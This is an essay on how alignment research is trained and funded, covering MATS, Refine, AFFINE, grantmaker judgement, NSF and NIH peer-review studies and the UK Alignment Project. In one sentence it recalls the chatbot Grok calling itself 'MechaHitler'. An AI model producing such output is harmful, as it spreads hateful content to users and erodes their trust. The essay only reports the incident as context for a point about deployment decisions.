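MATS publishes much more about its scholars than Refine did, but most of it concerns their competence and careers. For winter 2023–24, mentors assessed 56 scholars and thought that within a year 77% could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new AI safety organisation (MATS). None of these achievements requires a new research direction. Founding an organisation comes closest, and an advertisement for MATS's summer 2026 programme quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, who says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". But a new organisation can begin with someone else's agenda, as Hobbhahn had recommended.

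MATS followed up with scholars who continued their projects in an extension phase in spring 2024. It found that 75% had published results, whether as a paper, a forum post or a codebase. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. A third were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a PhD and 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations. The career percentages would fit a group of 18, so a third would be six people, but the 75% would not fit, so it may cover a different number of scholars. The figures do not separate theorists from experimenters, and "independent" may only mean self-employed, which would include someone with a personal grant to continue a mentor's project. Many may have chosen independent research because they had no job offer, since most of the scholars had wanted to join a leading AI company and MATS found no clear case of one who did.

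A 2025 survey of MATS alumni also does not show whether any of its 123 respondents went on to work on a problem that nobody had worked on before. The respondents came from across the programme's history, but successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer, according to an analysis of the survey. When respondents said how MATS had helped them, they most often mentioned better research skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21), all of which a good apprenticeship should provide.

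### Who wants people with new ideas?

In early 2024, MATS staff also interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about the kinds of researchers they wanted. yams and colleagues sort researchers into types. "Connectors", such as Christiano and Alex Turner, are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments. "Iterators" run many experiments quickly and learn from the results. "Amplifiers" are good at managing and communicating. Almost every kind of technical organisation wanted Iterators. Few wanted more Connectors, because most small groups had formed around one Connector's vision and needed people to carry it out. One interviewee also said that many "idea guys" don't have very good ideas.

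Funders of independent researchers told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals on a few existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. The argument from the lack of a paradigm supports the opposite preference. Their account also differs from that of Wentworth, who reported a shortage of good projects in 2021.

The study led MATS to favour Iterators when selecting scholars. In it, yams and colleagues also conclude that Connectors develop slowly, through long arguments with many experts, and that judging them by what they produce in ten weeks would do them a disservice. They write that MATS should work more like a residency than a bootcamp for Connectors. The preference for Iterators and the advice on Connectors both follow from the interviews, but together they mean MATS would treat future Connectors better while admitting relatively fewer of them.

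Critics replied that organisations' hiring needs are a poor guide to what alignment needs. One imagined a field with 10,000 interpretability researchers and 10 in agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs would be in interpretability, and nearly all the experts would call it the most promising direction, whether or not they were right. A programme that trained people for those jobs would make the imbalance worse. Kidd answered that the study described the job market without endorsing it. He said MATS wanted to keep supporting new ideas, within its constraints, "but we aren't Refine". He also warned that newcomers who choose theory have few chances of finding a mentor, a job or a grant.

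Another critic wanted a capable young person to be able to spend three years thinking about the problem afresh. Kidd thought this sounded much like an exploratory PhD, which often guarantees funding for three to five years. The critic doubted that many supervisors would really support a student whose work no academic community was set up to judge. A PhD comes closer than any training programme discussed here to the time that Wentworth thinks a newcomer needs, but the student still needs publications to get an academic job afterwards.

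Demand for Connectors may soon grow. In another 23 interviews at the end of 2025, MATS found that technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. This time MATS defined Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, a much higher standard than its earlier one of linking theory to experiments, so the expected change in demand may partly reflect the new definition. Some organisations also told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. If employers who work with fellows can't tell after three months, a funder who reads the final report probably can't either.

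### PIBBSS and AFFINE

PIBBSS recruits from other disciplines, which addresses the problem Shimi put first, the narrow pool of applicants. Shimi thought it had recruited a more varied cohort than Refine, though it too had trouble attracting people from the fields most distant from alignment, such as the social sciences. After closing Refine, he said that reaching such people was the main part of Refine's value that he did not expect MATS to provide, but that PIBBSS might. He was discussing only whom PIBBSS recruited. Whether its fellows kept their unusual perspectives is uncertain, because its donor worried about a drift towards mainstream interpretability.

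AFFINE, which held its first alignment seminar in 2026, relies more directly on the lack of a paradigm than any of the other programmes. Its organisers argue in their retrospective that researchers have not yet stated the core problems of alignment satisfactorily. Newcomers who need to impress funders within a few months therefore have to accept an existing frame too early, because they could not otherwise produce work that others can judge in that time. AFFINE tries to remove that pressure. It regards foundational philosophical thinking as the most useful skill to teach now, partly because it expects AI systems to be worse at this than at well-specified problems.

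Thirty people, most with a background in science or mathematics, spent a month together. Mentors gave talks and individual advice, but participants learned mostly from one another. They used an app to list topics they could explain and to book sessions with each other. The organisers chose this design because good mentors are scarce and because they thought having a mentor discourages initiative. The 19 credited mentors included Demski and Kosoy, who have also mentored for MATS. Participants therefore heard from some of the same theorists as MATS scholars, but they heard from more theorists and had less reason to adopt any one person's agenda.

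The organisers struggled to remove the pressure to produce. When they said they would not judge people on output, participants didn't believe them and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to say plainly that the seminar was for ambitious theory, and that nobody should work on anything they could make significant headway on in a month. Similarly, a researcher with an open-ended grant who expects to apply for another may choose safe projects even if the funder sincerely says that failure is acceptable.

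The organisers surveyed participants a month after the seminar. On scales of one to ten, participants gave it 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its impact on their understanding of alignment and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. On average, they were still in touch with 7.3 people from the seminar. The organisers say that the numbers "don't matter", and that the best measure of success would be how freely participants had learned to think. They believe they succeeded in this but cannot measure it. The retrospective does not include the seminar's cost or a count of research outputs. The organisers admit mistakes, including an unclear purpose at the start and too many scheduled activities. They plan another seminar as early as the end of 2026, and a fellowship for people who want to think for longer.

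That fellowship could be a better test than the seminar. Counting papers after the month-long seminar would make little sense, because the organisers had told participants not to aim for quick results. But if AFFINE's rationale is right, some participants will eventually state a problem in a way that other researchers find useful, and people can check for this after a few years.

### Counting new directions

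| Programme | Participants | Length | Source of the research direction | Participants with a new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | 5 | 3 months | The participant | 0, judged by Shimi a few weeks later |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 63 | About 10 weeks, with a possible extension | Mainly the mentor | Not reported |
| AFFINE, 2026 | 30 | 1 month | The participant, with help from peers | Not reported |

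Only Shimi asked how many participants had come out with a new research direction. He is also the only organiser in the table who called his programme a failure, partly because he set a much harder target. The three programmes look almost equally good on the measure they share, which is whether participants would recommend them. Scholars gave MATS 9.2 out of 10, AFFINE's participants gave it 9.1, and everyone at Refine would highly recommend it. Participants evidently enjoy spending a few weeks among clever people who care about the same problem, whether or not a mentor chooses their topic, so a funder can't use their satisfaction to judge which design produces new directions.

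The average result would not settle the question either. If each participant had a 2% chance of founding a valuable new direction, a cohort of 30 would have a 45% chance of including at least one founder, and a cohort of 63 would have a 72% chance. A single success might justify the programme's whole cost, yet it would hardly change the average publication rate or survey score. An evaluator would have to check what each participant was working on several years later to find it.

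MATS could do this best, because it has many alumni and far more applicants than places. It could ask researchers from several schools to read anonymised descriptions of former applicants' current work and judge whether each person's main question was new. Comparing scholars with applicants MATS narrowly rejected would give some idea of how much the programme contributed. The judges would disagree about some cases, since a question that seems new to an interpretability researcher may be familiar to someone in agent foundations. They would probably disagree even more about which new questions were worth asking.

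## Does the argument favour projects that funders cannot judge?

When researchers disagree about which new questions are worth asking, a funder who pays for new questions may have no good way to tell whether the money achieved anything. Critics object that researchers may then have an incentive never to commit to a definite problem. They also argue that rival schools may already share some standards for which problems matter, and that researchers could work on those problems. A third objection is that a funder who can't judge the work has to go by something else, such as whom the applicant knows, and may end up with a poor set of grants. Dunja raised a version of this objection by remarking that crackpots could also call their agendas preparadigmatic.

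### Paid to keep exploring

An alignment researcher from outside effective altruism raised the incentive problem in an online discussion. The researcher had seen the claim that the whole field is preparadigmatic almost only among effective altruists and rationalists, although people elsewhere also said that alignment needed fresh ideas. Several funding managers in effective altruism had said publicly that they wanted to fund preparadigmatic research, and the researcher warned that this created "a great incentive" for the people they paid never to move beyond that stage. Readers seemed to encourage this too, since posts that used a particular paradigm to design a way of aligning AI seldom became very popular, while posts about the lack of a paradigm, or about the first steps of a new one, sometimes did.

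An example with invented numbers illustrates how the incentive could work. Suppose a fund renews 70% of its grants to people who are still exploring, because nobody can say that they have failed. A researcher who commits to a definite problem has a 40% chance of solving it within a year, which guarantees renewal. If the fund also renews a share *r* of those who try and fail, committing gives a 0.4 + 0.6*r* chance of renewal. Committing is then as safe as exploring only if *r* is at least one half. A fund that wants people to commit therefore has to renew many of those who make an honest attempt and fail, or renew fewer of those who are still exploring.

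The evidence that funders create this incentive is mixed. The researcher's point about popular posts was an impression, and funders have often asked for the opposite of endless exploration. Open Philanthropy told MIRI in 2016 that it wanted a case it could evaluate more easily, and funders who spoke to MATS in early 2024 wanted more proposals on existing directions. Adam Gleave of the Long-Term Future Fund, who was patient with Joe Collman, still planned to give more weight to concrete output next time. The incentive is probably strongest for someone who depends on one or two sympathetic managers.

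The same researcher also pointed out that MIRI's work and Paul Christiano's proposals are paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense within their own community, even though the wider field of machine learning doesn't accept them. A researcher can therefore do routine work inside a small school and describe it as exploration, and a grantmaker who belongs to that school may not notice.

### Problems that rival schools recognise

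Thomas Kwa thinks that people in alignment misunderstand what a field without a paradigm should do. On his reading of Kuhn, an approach becomes a paradigm by doing better than its competitors on a few problems that people in the field already "recognize as acute". Kwa concludes that alignment researchers should look for problems that matter to several camps. He lists five camps, and puts Christiano and Nate Soares of MIRI in different ones.

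This puts him at odds with John Wentworth, who told independent researchers to put a lot of effort into explaining their frames. Kwa doubts that rival schools will all come to accept some average of their views by explaining themselves to one another. He expects them to converge when somebody gets a result so impressive that sceptics have to take the frame behind it seriously. He therefore thinks researchers should talk to other schools to find out which problems those schools care about, and then use their own tools to work on them.

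Kuhn's history of electricity largely supports Kwa, since Franklin's theory won acceptance by explaining the Leyden jar, which puzzled everyone who studied electricity. But nobody could have posed that problem before the jar existed, and its inventors were following a weak theory of their own. Kwa partly allows for this in a later addition to his comment, where he says that researchers first need to develop their frames by using them to solve some problems.

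A funder can apply Kwa's standard more easily to a renewal than to a first application. Oliver Habryka partially changed his mind about Alex Turner's work, and the machine learning researcher praised MIRI's logical induction. Neither body of work founded a paradigm, but both reactions are small examples of the recognition across schools that Kwa has in mind. If funders had required such recognition in advance, they might not have supported either body of work.

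Kwa's test would also miss some problems that deserve attention. Five camps could agree that a problem matters partly because it is easy to state, and overlook one that none of them can describe yet. Conceptual research is supposed to find problems of the second kind. The test can show that such research has succeeded, but it gives a funder little help in deciding how long to wait for results.

### A hundred applications

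Selecting good projects is difficult partly because weak applications can greatly outnumber good ones. Suppose a fund receives 100 applications, of which 5 are good and 95 are weak. If it accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones, it makes 23 grants, and only 4 of them (17%) go to good projects. The fund judges four out of five applications correctly, but there are so many weak ones that it still accepts 19 of them.

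Suppose a fund receives *g* good and *w* weak applications and accepts a fraction *a* of the good ones and *b* of the weak ones. The good share of its portfolio is then *ga* / (*ga* + *wb*). For a given *g* and *w*, this share depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so accepting more of both in the same proportion does not raise it. If experts share no standard, the ratio will probably fall. The number of weak applications may also rise, because applicants can't easily tell that their ideas are weak.

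| Invented scenario | Good grants | Weak grants | Good share | What a good project must be worth, in multiples of one grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund accepts 80% of good and 20% of weak applications | 4 | 19 | 17% | 5.75 |
| Fund accepts 60% of good and 40% of weak applications | 3 | 38 | 7% | 13.7 |
| As in the first row, with twice as many weak applications | 4 | 38 | 9.5% | 10.5 |

The last column shows how much a good project must be worth for the whole portfolio to break even, assuming that all grants cost the same and weak projects are worth nothing. A portfolio in which only 7% of projects are good is not necessarily a mistake, since a good project might be worth a hundred times its cost. But with worse judgement, each good project has to be worth more than twice as much to justify the spending. A fund with a budget for only 23 grants would get 4 good projects in the first scenario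 but fewer than 2 on average in the second.

No real fund knows what share of its applications are good, but for any given share, its acceptance rate limits how many of its grants can be good. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications. If only 5% of the applications had been good, good projects could have made up at most 13% of the grants, even if the managers had recognised every one. For half the grants to be good, at least 19% of the applications would have had to be good. These figures are for the whole fund, and the share of good applications in conceptual research could be higher or lower.

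### When another funder has already said no

The problem gets worse for a donor who mainly sees projects others have refused, a form of adverse selection. Linch Zhang, who worked for the Long-Term Future Fund as a volunteer and occasional contractor, describes it in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). If a fairly well-known project still has no money, existing funders may have examined it and found a problem they can't make public.

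The fund that accepts 80% of good applications and 20% of weak ones leaves behind 1 good project and 76 weak ones. A second donor with equally good, independent judgement who chooses among these would expect to make 0.8 good grants and 15.2 weak ones. Only 5% of those grants would be good, the same as if the donor had picked at random from the original hundred. If both funders had the weaker judgement in the table, the second would also end up at 5%, but the first would have left behind 2 good projects instead of 1. When funders judge badly, an earlier rejection is less informative and a second funder has more good projects left to find.

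Zhang gives anonymised examples of what funders discover. One academic sought funding for a supposedly new line of research in a subject that none of the fund's managers knew. Zhang found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said that the approach was common there. Another applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from the viewpoint of a discipline rarely represented in the field, the kind of project that the argument for funding newcomers with unusual knowledge supports. An acquaintance in that general discipline thought that the applicant's published work lacked rigour. Perhaps the most common reason for refusal in Zhang's list was that the fund had supported the applicant before and found the results mediocre.

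Some donors didn't make such checks. A few told one of the fund's managers that they had supported a project because they were confident the fund would have done so anyway, only more slowly. In several cases the fund had already turned the project down. Zhang also describes worrying about an applicant's history, starting to investigate, and learning that another funder had simply gone ahead. None of the worries came true. Zhang adds that funders who coordinate closely may make the same mistakes, so independent donors could fund unusual projects that the others have missed.

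A commenter from Manifund was less concerned about bad grants. If one project in a hundred is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest do nothing, funding all hundred gains 600. If instead two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding everything loses 1,000, so careful filtering matters much more. The commenter thought longtermist projects were more like the first case. Most failed theory only uses up money and a few years of someone's life, which suggests that theoretical work fits the first case too. An exception is theory that helps companies build more powerful systems. One application in Zhang's list used the right vocabulary and had endorsements, but the managers could not see how the work differed from ordinary research to make AI more capable.

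### Grant review in other sciences

Pfeffer, Salancik and Leblebici (1976), in *The effect of uncertainty on the use of social influence*, studied grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to test whether acquaintance matters more in fields with less developed paradigms. Pfeffer (1993), in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, reports that a university's presence on the NSF's advisory board was more strongly related to the grants it received in such fields, even after controlling for the size and quality of departments.

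Researchers in this area treat paradigm development as a matter of degree. Lodahl and Gordon surveyed staff in 20 departments of physics, chemistry, sociology and political science, and asked them to rank seven fields by how much people in each field agreed on theory and methods. Respondents largely agreed on the ranking. Others have used indirect signs, such as the length of dissertation abstracts, reasoning that people who share a vocabulary need fewer words. A scale built from signs like these correlated above 0.8 with the survey results.

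Studies of journals found a similar pattern. Pfeffer and two colleagues reported in 1977 that having members on editorial boards raised a university's share of publications more in fields with less developed paradigms. In a study of seven fields, Yoels found that chief editors in the social sciences were more likely to be influenced by shared affiliation when they appointed editors. The support was weaker in a survey of editors in four fields, who were only somewhat more likely to consider an author's institution or whether they knew the author where paradigms were less developed.

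This fits the selection objection, but Pfeffer's summary doesn't give the size of the effect in the grant study, and an association with board membership need not mean favouritism. Board members may know things about their colleagues' work that published results don't show, which would be most useful in a field where publications are hard to interpret. Habryka could defend his reliance on referrals on the same grounds. Fields with weak paradigms also differ from physics in many other ways, any of which might affect how committees decide.

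Cole, Cole and Simon tested how much a grant depends on the choice of reviewers in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981). They took 150 proposals that the NSF had recently decided on, 25 funded and 25 unfunded in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and sent them to new reviewers. Harnad explains in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (1985) that the researchers ranked the proposals by their old and new average ratings and counted how many moved between the top and bottom halves. A quarter did, which is midway between perfect agreement, where none would move, and pure chance, where half would. They concluded that whether a proposal is funded depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on luck in the choice of reviewers.

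Harnad thought this made the results sound more dramatic than they were. The old and new average ratings had correlations of 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics, and the count of "reversals" only restated those figures. The proposals good enough to fund did not make up exactly half of the NSF's pool, and its officers read the reviewers' comments as well as the ratings. In economics it also used a panel, which the experiment did not reproduce. Each average came from only about four reviewers. By a standard statistical formula, tripling the number of reviewers would raise a correlation of 0.62 to about 0.83, if their disagreements were independent. Harnad also objected to treating disagreement as chance, because two competent people can have good reasons for different verdicts.

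The correlation was slightly higher in economics than in the other two programmes. Reviewers agreed no more in physics than in the social sciences, which Garfield's *Refereeing and Peer Review* (1993) calls one of the study's most surprising results. This weakens the claim that funders can't judge alignment because it lacks a paradigm, since a well-developed paradigm did not make physicists agree more about new proposals. A commentary by a co-author of the 1981 study, responding to Cicchetti's *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1993), argues that people at the frontier of any science disagree about what is promising, so funders will inevitably reject many worthwhile proposals and accept some of little value.

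The wider NSF project also found little sign of favouritism. Mitroff and Chubin, in *Peer Review at the NSF*, describe its first phase, in which researchers read the reviews of more than 250 proposals and analysed 1,200 applicants from 1975. According to Garfield, highly rated proposals tended to be funded, an applicant's age and track record had little effect, and reviewers at prestigious universities did not favour applicants from similar universities. These findings and those of Pfeffer and colleagues can both be true because the two groups measured different things. Reviewers can judge proposals fairly while universities with a seat on the board still do better overall.

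Neither body of research covers a field quite like alignment. Economics had a fairly strong consensus for a social science, which is why Pfeffer expected it to compete better for resources than the study of organisations. Physicists who disagree about a proposal on semiconductors seldom doubt that solid-state physics is worth doing, but alignment experts do disagree about whether whole research directions are worthwhile, as they did over MIRI. The studies give a funder reason to expect that experts' judgements of proposals within a direction will be very noisy and will somewhat favour acquaintances, but they don't show how badly experts would choose between directions.

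### How well do alignment grantmakers judge?

Wentworth's 2021 guide described grantmakers with money left over, but two years later, in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, he wrote that within a month or two grantmaking had gone from being short of good projects to being short of money. His evidence was mostly word of mouth, though he had also heard that the Long-Term Future Fund could no longer afford all the grants it wanted to make. Errors in selection do more harm when money is short, because each weak project that gets a grant takes the place of another project.

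Commenters on his post disagreed about how well funders choose. Wentworth thought that alignment funders had generally understood the problem well enough to direct money towards useful work. Another participant, who had talked with funders, said that they made most decisions on "mostly superficial markers" and seldom examined technical details, and suspected that distributing money blindly would not be much worse. This claim is not absurd, since in the invented example 5% of a blindly chosen portfolio is good, compared with 7% for the weaker of the two funders. But it rests on one person's conversations, and Habryka's detailed criticisms of Turner's work show that at least some managers did engage with the research.

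A different participant suggested that size mattered more than quality. By that person's count, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, with a median of $239,000, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, with a median of $19,000. Since large and small grants may take similar effort to administer, an established organisation might find it easier to get $1 million than an individual would to get $10,000. Someone replied that the real division was between applicants grantmakers knew and those they didn't. The first participant agreed this was a better description, and it is also what one would expect from the research by Pfeffer and colleagues.

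The head of CAIP, an AI policy advocacy group, later made a broader criticism about grantmakers' experience. He looked up the careers of AI safety grantmaking staff at five funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Six people had other experience outside effective altruism, such as fundraising or running a non-profit team. He had a grievance, because Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund had both refused to fund his group. He was also writing about policy work, and his complaint matters less for theory, since experience at a health charity would not help anyone assess a theorem about abstraction.

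His stronger point was that these grantmakers get little feedback. A malaria funder can learn from infection rates which of its grants worked, but a funder trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may not find out in time. Citations are a poor substitute because researchers can cite one another without reducing any risk. Agent foundations has the same problem, so a manager with ten years of experience in the field may be more confident than a newcomer without being more accurate.

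Grantmakers are also short of time. One who left Coefficient Giving in 2026 estimated in March of that year that only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating AI safety grants, and expected them to direct more than $1 billion during the year. The grantmaker regularly saw plausible proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to examine them properly. A proposal that seems obviously good to a specialist may also not seem so to the executive who has to approve it, so a theorist with an unfamiliar idea may have to rely on the specialist to explain it to someone with less time and less background.

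### More money, weaker field?

Wentworth also worried that large sums would harm a field where nobody can reliably recognise success. He argued that ordinary researchers have more influence over which ideas spread than the best researchers do, so a field can fill up with useless work even if its best people know better. His example was psychology, where studies that later failed to replicate had become very successful. He expected that if a government put $100 billion into alignment, irrelevant projects would take over more than 90% of the field, and the people running them would then advise on later grants.

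This would be worse than the case in the third row of the table, because weak researchers would also become the judges. The fund's judgement would decline as its applications got weaker, and the two effects would multiply. If the number of weak applications doubled and the fund also fell to accepting 60% of good projects and 40% of weak ones, only 3.8% of its grants would go to good projects. That is still better than choosing at random, since good projects would make up 2.6% of applications.

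One critic answered with the example of French mathematics. France has many secure, publicly funded posts, and by the critic's count its mathematicians have won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the much larger United States. The critic said Wentworth's own research looked more like academic mathematics than like cancer research, which Wentworth had used to illustrate the danger. Someone else objected that mathematicians can check a proof. But a paper on alignment may contain valid mathematics and still have nothing to do with how AI systems behave. This is a good objection, and it limits the French example to the part of theoretical alignment that others can verify.

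### Illegible problems

A funder might still do well to support work it can barely judge, if the work it can judge attracts enough money anyway. There is some evidence for this outside AI. Lodahl and Gordon found that American physical sciences received much more money than social sciences, even after allowing for the size and quality of departments. They thought policymakers could be more certain of getting results from the more developed fields.

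In 2025 Wei Dai gave a reason to think that something similar happens in AI safety, with worse consequences. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it, so that they probably won't deploy a system while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is one they may overlook. Solving a legible problem can have little value or even do harm, because it removes a reason to wait while the illegible problems remain. Researchers and funders are also likely to overlook problems that leaders find obscure, so those problems get less attention than they deserve. Wei Dai concludes that making illegible problems legible is the most valuable work, above trying to solve them directly.

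Readers questioned the assumption that leaders would delay deployment until known problems were solved. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If companies deploy systems whatever problems remain, then solving a well-understood problem reduces risk without making deployment happen sooner. Companies' willingness to wait can change, so Wei Dai's argument may hold only for some periods or companies. He also acknowledges a reply, which he attributes to Christiano, that people may need to solve easier, better-understood problems first, such as aligning present models, to learn how to solve the obscure ones.

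Wei Dai describes problems as legible or illegible, but a funder has to judge projects, and a project can be legible even if its subject is not. For example, someone might propose to explain a neglected danger to ten policymakers and find out whether they then recognise it. The proposal has a clear test, and passing it would be a success on Wei Dai's terms. His argument therefore supports people who turn obscure worries into problems that others can understand. It gives much less support to researchers whose work remains obscure after years of grants.

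Neglect also does not make a particular applicant better. In the invented example, moving from the better judgement to the worse one cuts the share of good projects in the portfolio from 17% to 7%. To make up for this, good projects in the neglected area would have to be worth about 2.4 times as much as good projects elsewhere. That is easy to believe of a potentially catastrophic problem that hardly anyone is studying, but harder to believe if the area is neglected because many competent people looked at it and gave up.

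### Easy problems and private ideas

Funders who insist on results they can easily judge also change what people work on. When a critic suggested that interpretability suffers less from bad funding because experiments give quick feedback, Wentworth replied that the worst dangers are where feedback is poor, since people can see the other problems coming and will fix them without much research. He agreed that interpretability might provide a useful foundation for harder work, but thought that if everyone in the field followed good feedback, they would ignore the problems most likely to kill people. AFFINE's organisers noticed a similar pressure on newcomers.

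Rewarding finished results leads researchers to choose small, safe problems, but rewarding open-ended exploration may attract people who never finish anything. Wentworth's argument also has a weakness as a guide to grants, since poor feedback does not make a problem dangerous, and many harmless questions are equally hard to test.

Some applicants have a reason not to publish good work. In May 2023 a programmer who hoped to do alignment research full-time said that funders wanted public evidence of ability. The programmer was interested in Wentworth's ideas about abstraction, but feared that any real advance there would also help companies build more powerful AI. The concern is reasonable, but a funder can't distinguish a researcher who is hiding a dangerous insight from one who has none. Applicants could solve this by showing the work privately to someone the funder trusts, if they can reach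 such a person.

### Work that only specialists can judge

Some work that a grantmaker finds impenetrable is clear to a few specialists, as MIRI's paper on reflection was to its external reviewer. Vanessa Kosoy's research may be similar, since Habryka's failure to find a simple explanation of her agenda shows only that the agenda was hard for him and the people he asked. Similarly, in two of Zhang's examples, the fund's managers couldn't answer a question themselves but settled it with a phone call or message to someone in the right discipline.

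A fund that asks specialists whether an application is correct and new will reject many weak ones, including most of those from crackpots. That alone could considerably raise the share of good projects in its portfolio. The fund will learn much less by asking whether the whole research direction deserves money, because specialists in a small school will mostly say yes and people in rival schools will mostly say no.

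## How can a funder choose when experts share no standard?

Specialists can tell a fund whether an application is correct and new, but someone still has to decide which research directions deserve money. A funder can ask a panel of experts and accept that its members will disagree. It can also award grants in ways that depend less on agreement, such as supporting people for many years, choosing by lottery among plausible applications, or giving several people their own budgets. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from medical research, where experts often disagree about a proposal but seldom about whether its whole field is a mistake.

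### What a panel can predict

Averaging a panel's scores helps when reviewers apply the same standard and make independent mistakes, because their errors partly cancel and the average comes closer to the score that standard would give. If they apply different standards, the average is a compromise between those standards, and adding reviewers makes it more stable but no more likely to be right.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sends each application to one of about 200 committees of scientists. Up to three members read it and give initial scores. The committee drops the weakest 40 to 50% of applications, then discusses the rest, and all the members score them. NIH converts these scores into percentiles, in which 0 is best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out.

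Among the 137,215 research project grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008, those with worse reviewer scores tended to produce less. After adjusting for applicants' publications, earlier grants, career stages and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) went with 7.3% fewer papers, 14.8% fewer citations and 22.1% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%. Without any adjustments, the difference in citations was 18.6%, so most of it reflected something reviewers saw that an applicant's CV would not have shown.

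But the scores poorly predict how any single grant will turn out. Among grants in the best 20 percentiles, they explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Both findings can be true because results vary so much. The average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. If one funder backed twenty projects and another backed twenty with scores one standard deviation worse, I roughly calculate that the first group would get more citations only about three times in five. NIH makes thousands of grants and benefits from a small average advantage, but a fund that supports twenty theorists may never notice it.

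Citations measure what other scientists in a field go on to use, so the NIH results show that a panel can predict its own field's later opinion. That is useful in medicine, where it eventually becomes clear whether a treatment works. But if a school of alignment researchers is wrong about which problems matter, a panel of its members could predict very well which papers the school will cite and still fund the wrong work. The NIH data also leave out rejected applications, so they can't show how many good ones the panels missed.

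Evidence from NIH grants suggests that individual judgement can be useful. About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than the 50th percentile. NIH had almost certainly made an exception to fund them, and they did better than their scores would suggest. The staff who made these exceptions seem to have noticed something the committee had missed or undervalued, though people who make only a few exceptions can choose the clearest cases.

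### Disagreement and novelty

Pier and her colleagues (2018) reproduced the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among reviewers of the same application, in either their scores or their written comments. This was a hard test, because NIH had eventually funded every application. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, some had been funded immediately and others only after revision, so the reviewers had to tell excellent proposals from good ones. But this narrow range doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because agreement was still low in another experiment where 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH applications, half of which NIH had turned down.

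The 1981 experiment with proposals to the National Science Foundation found more agreement, but it compared averages of about four reviewers. The correlation between two such averages was 0.62, from which the formula for adding reviewers, applied in reverse, gives an estimate of only about 0.29 between two individual reviewers. A grantmaker who asks one expert about an application, as alignment funders often do, should therefore expect a rather different answer from a second expert.

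Discussion among reviewers may not help either. Biocompare reports that the same research group had found that discussion after initial scoring increases disagreement between groups of reviewers. Presumably the members of each group converge on their own view. In alignment, a panel's decision could depend on which schools of thought were represented, and unanimity would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

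*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether evaluators treat unusual ideas differently from familiar ones. The researchers ran a grant competition at a leading research university and assigned evaluators to proposals at random, so that harsh reviewers would not systematically get the weaker proposals. The competition produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators were harsher the closer a proposal was to their own field, as Foss (2014) reports in *Evaluating New Ideas*.

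*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, measured a penalty for novelty. A proposal one standard deviation more novel than another ranked 4.5 percentile points lower on average. Doubts about feasibility explained less than half of this penalty. Further tests suggested that evaluators ranked novel proposals lower because they lacked information about the new ideas, not because they were protecting their own interests.

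A drop of 4.5 points is small in a competition that funds half its applicants, but in one that funds only the top 7.5%, it moves a proposal from the 95th percentile to just below the cutoff. If unfamiliar ideas score lower because reviewers have too little information about them, a funder could reduce the penalty by giving applicants with such ideas more time to explain them.

The result about closeness gives some reason to doubt the expectation that specialists in a small school will mostly approve of its research. A close colleague can recognise an old idea or a hidden difficulty that an outsider would miss. But the medical researchers did not have to decide whether their own subject should exist. The few observations from MIRI's review do fit the expectation, since Paul Christiano had thought about alignment longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.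 Specialists may therefore be strict about a particular proposal but generous about the direction it belongs to, which is another reason to ask them only about the proposal.

### Two open calls in alignment

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project to applicants on 30 July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, and 60 won grants. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the winners, from eight countries, on 20 February 2026. By then new partners, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, had raised total funding from £15 million to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

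About 700 applications failed at the first stage and 41 at the second. AISI's *How to apply* allowed only one week between the deadline for short expressions of interest and the announcement of the shortlist. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from an AISI "research sponsor", who did not sit on the panel that assessed them. Such help could reduce a penalty for unfamiliar ideas, but applicants received it only after passing the first stage, where the reading was quickest.

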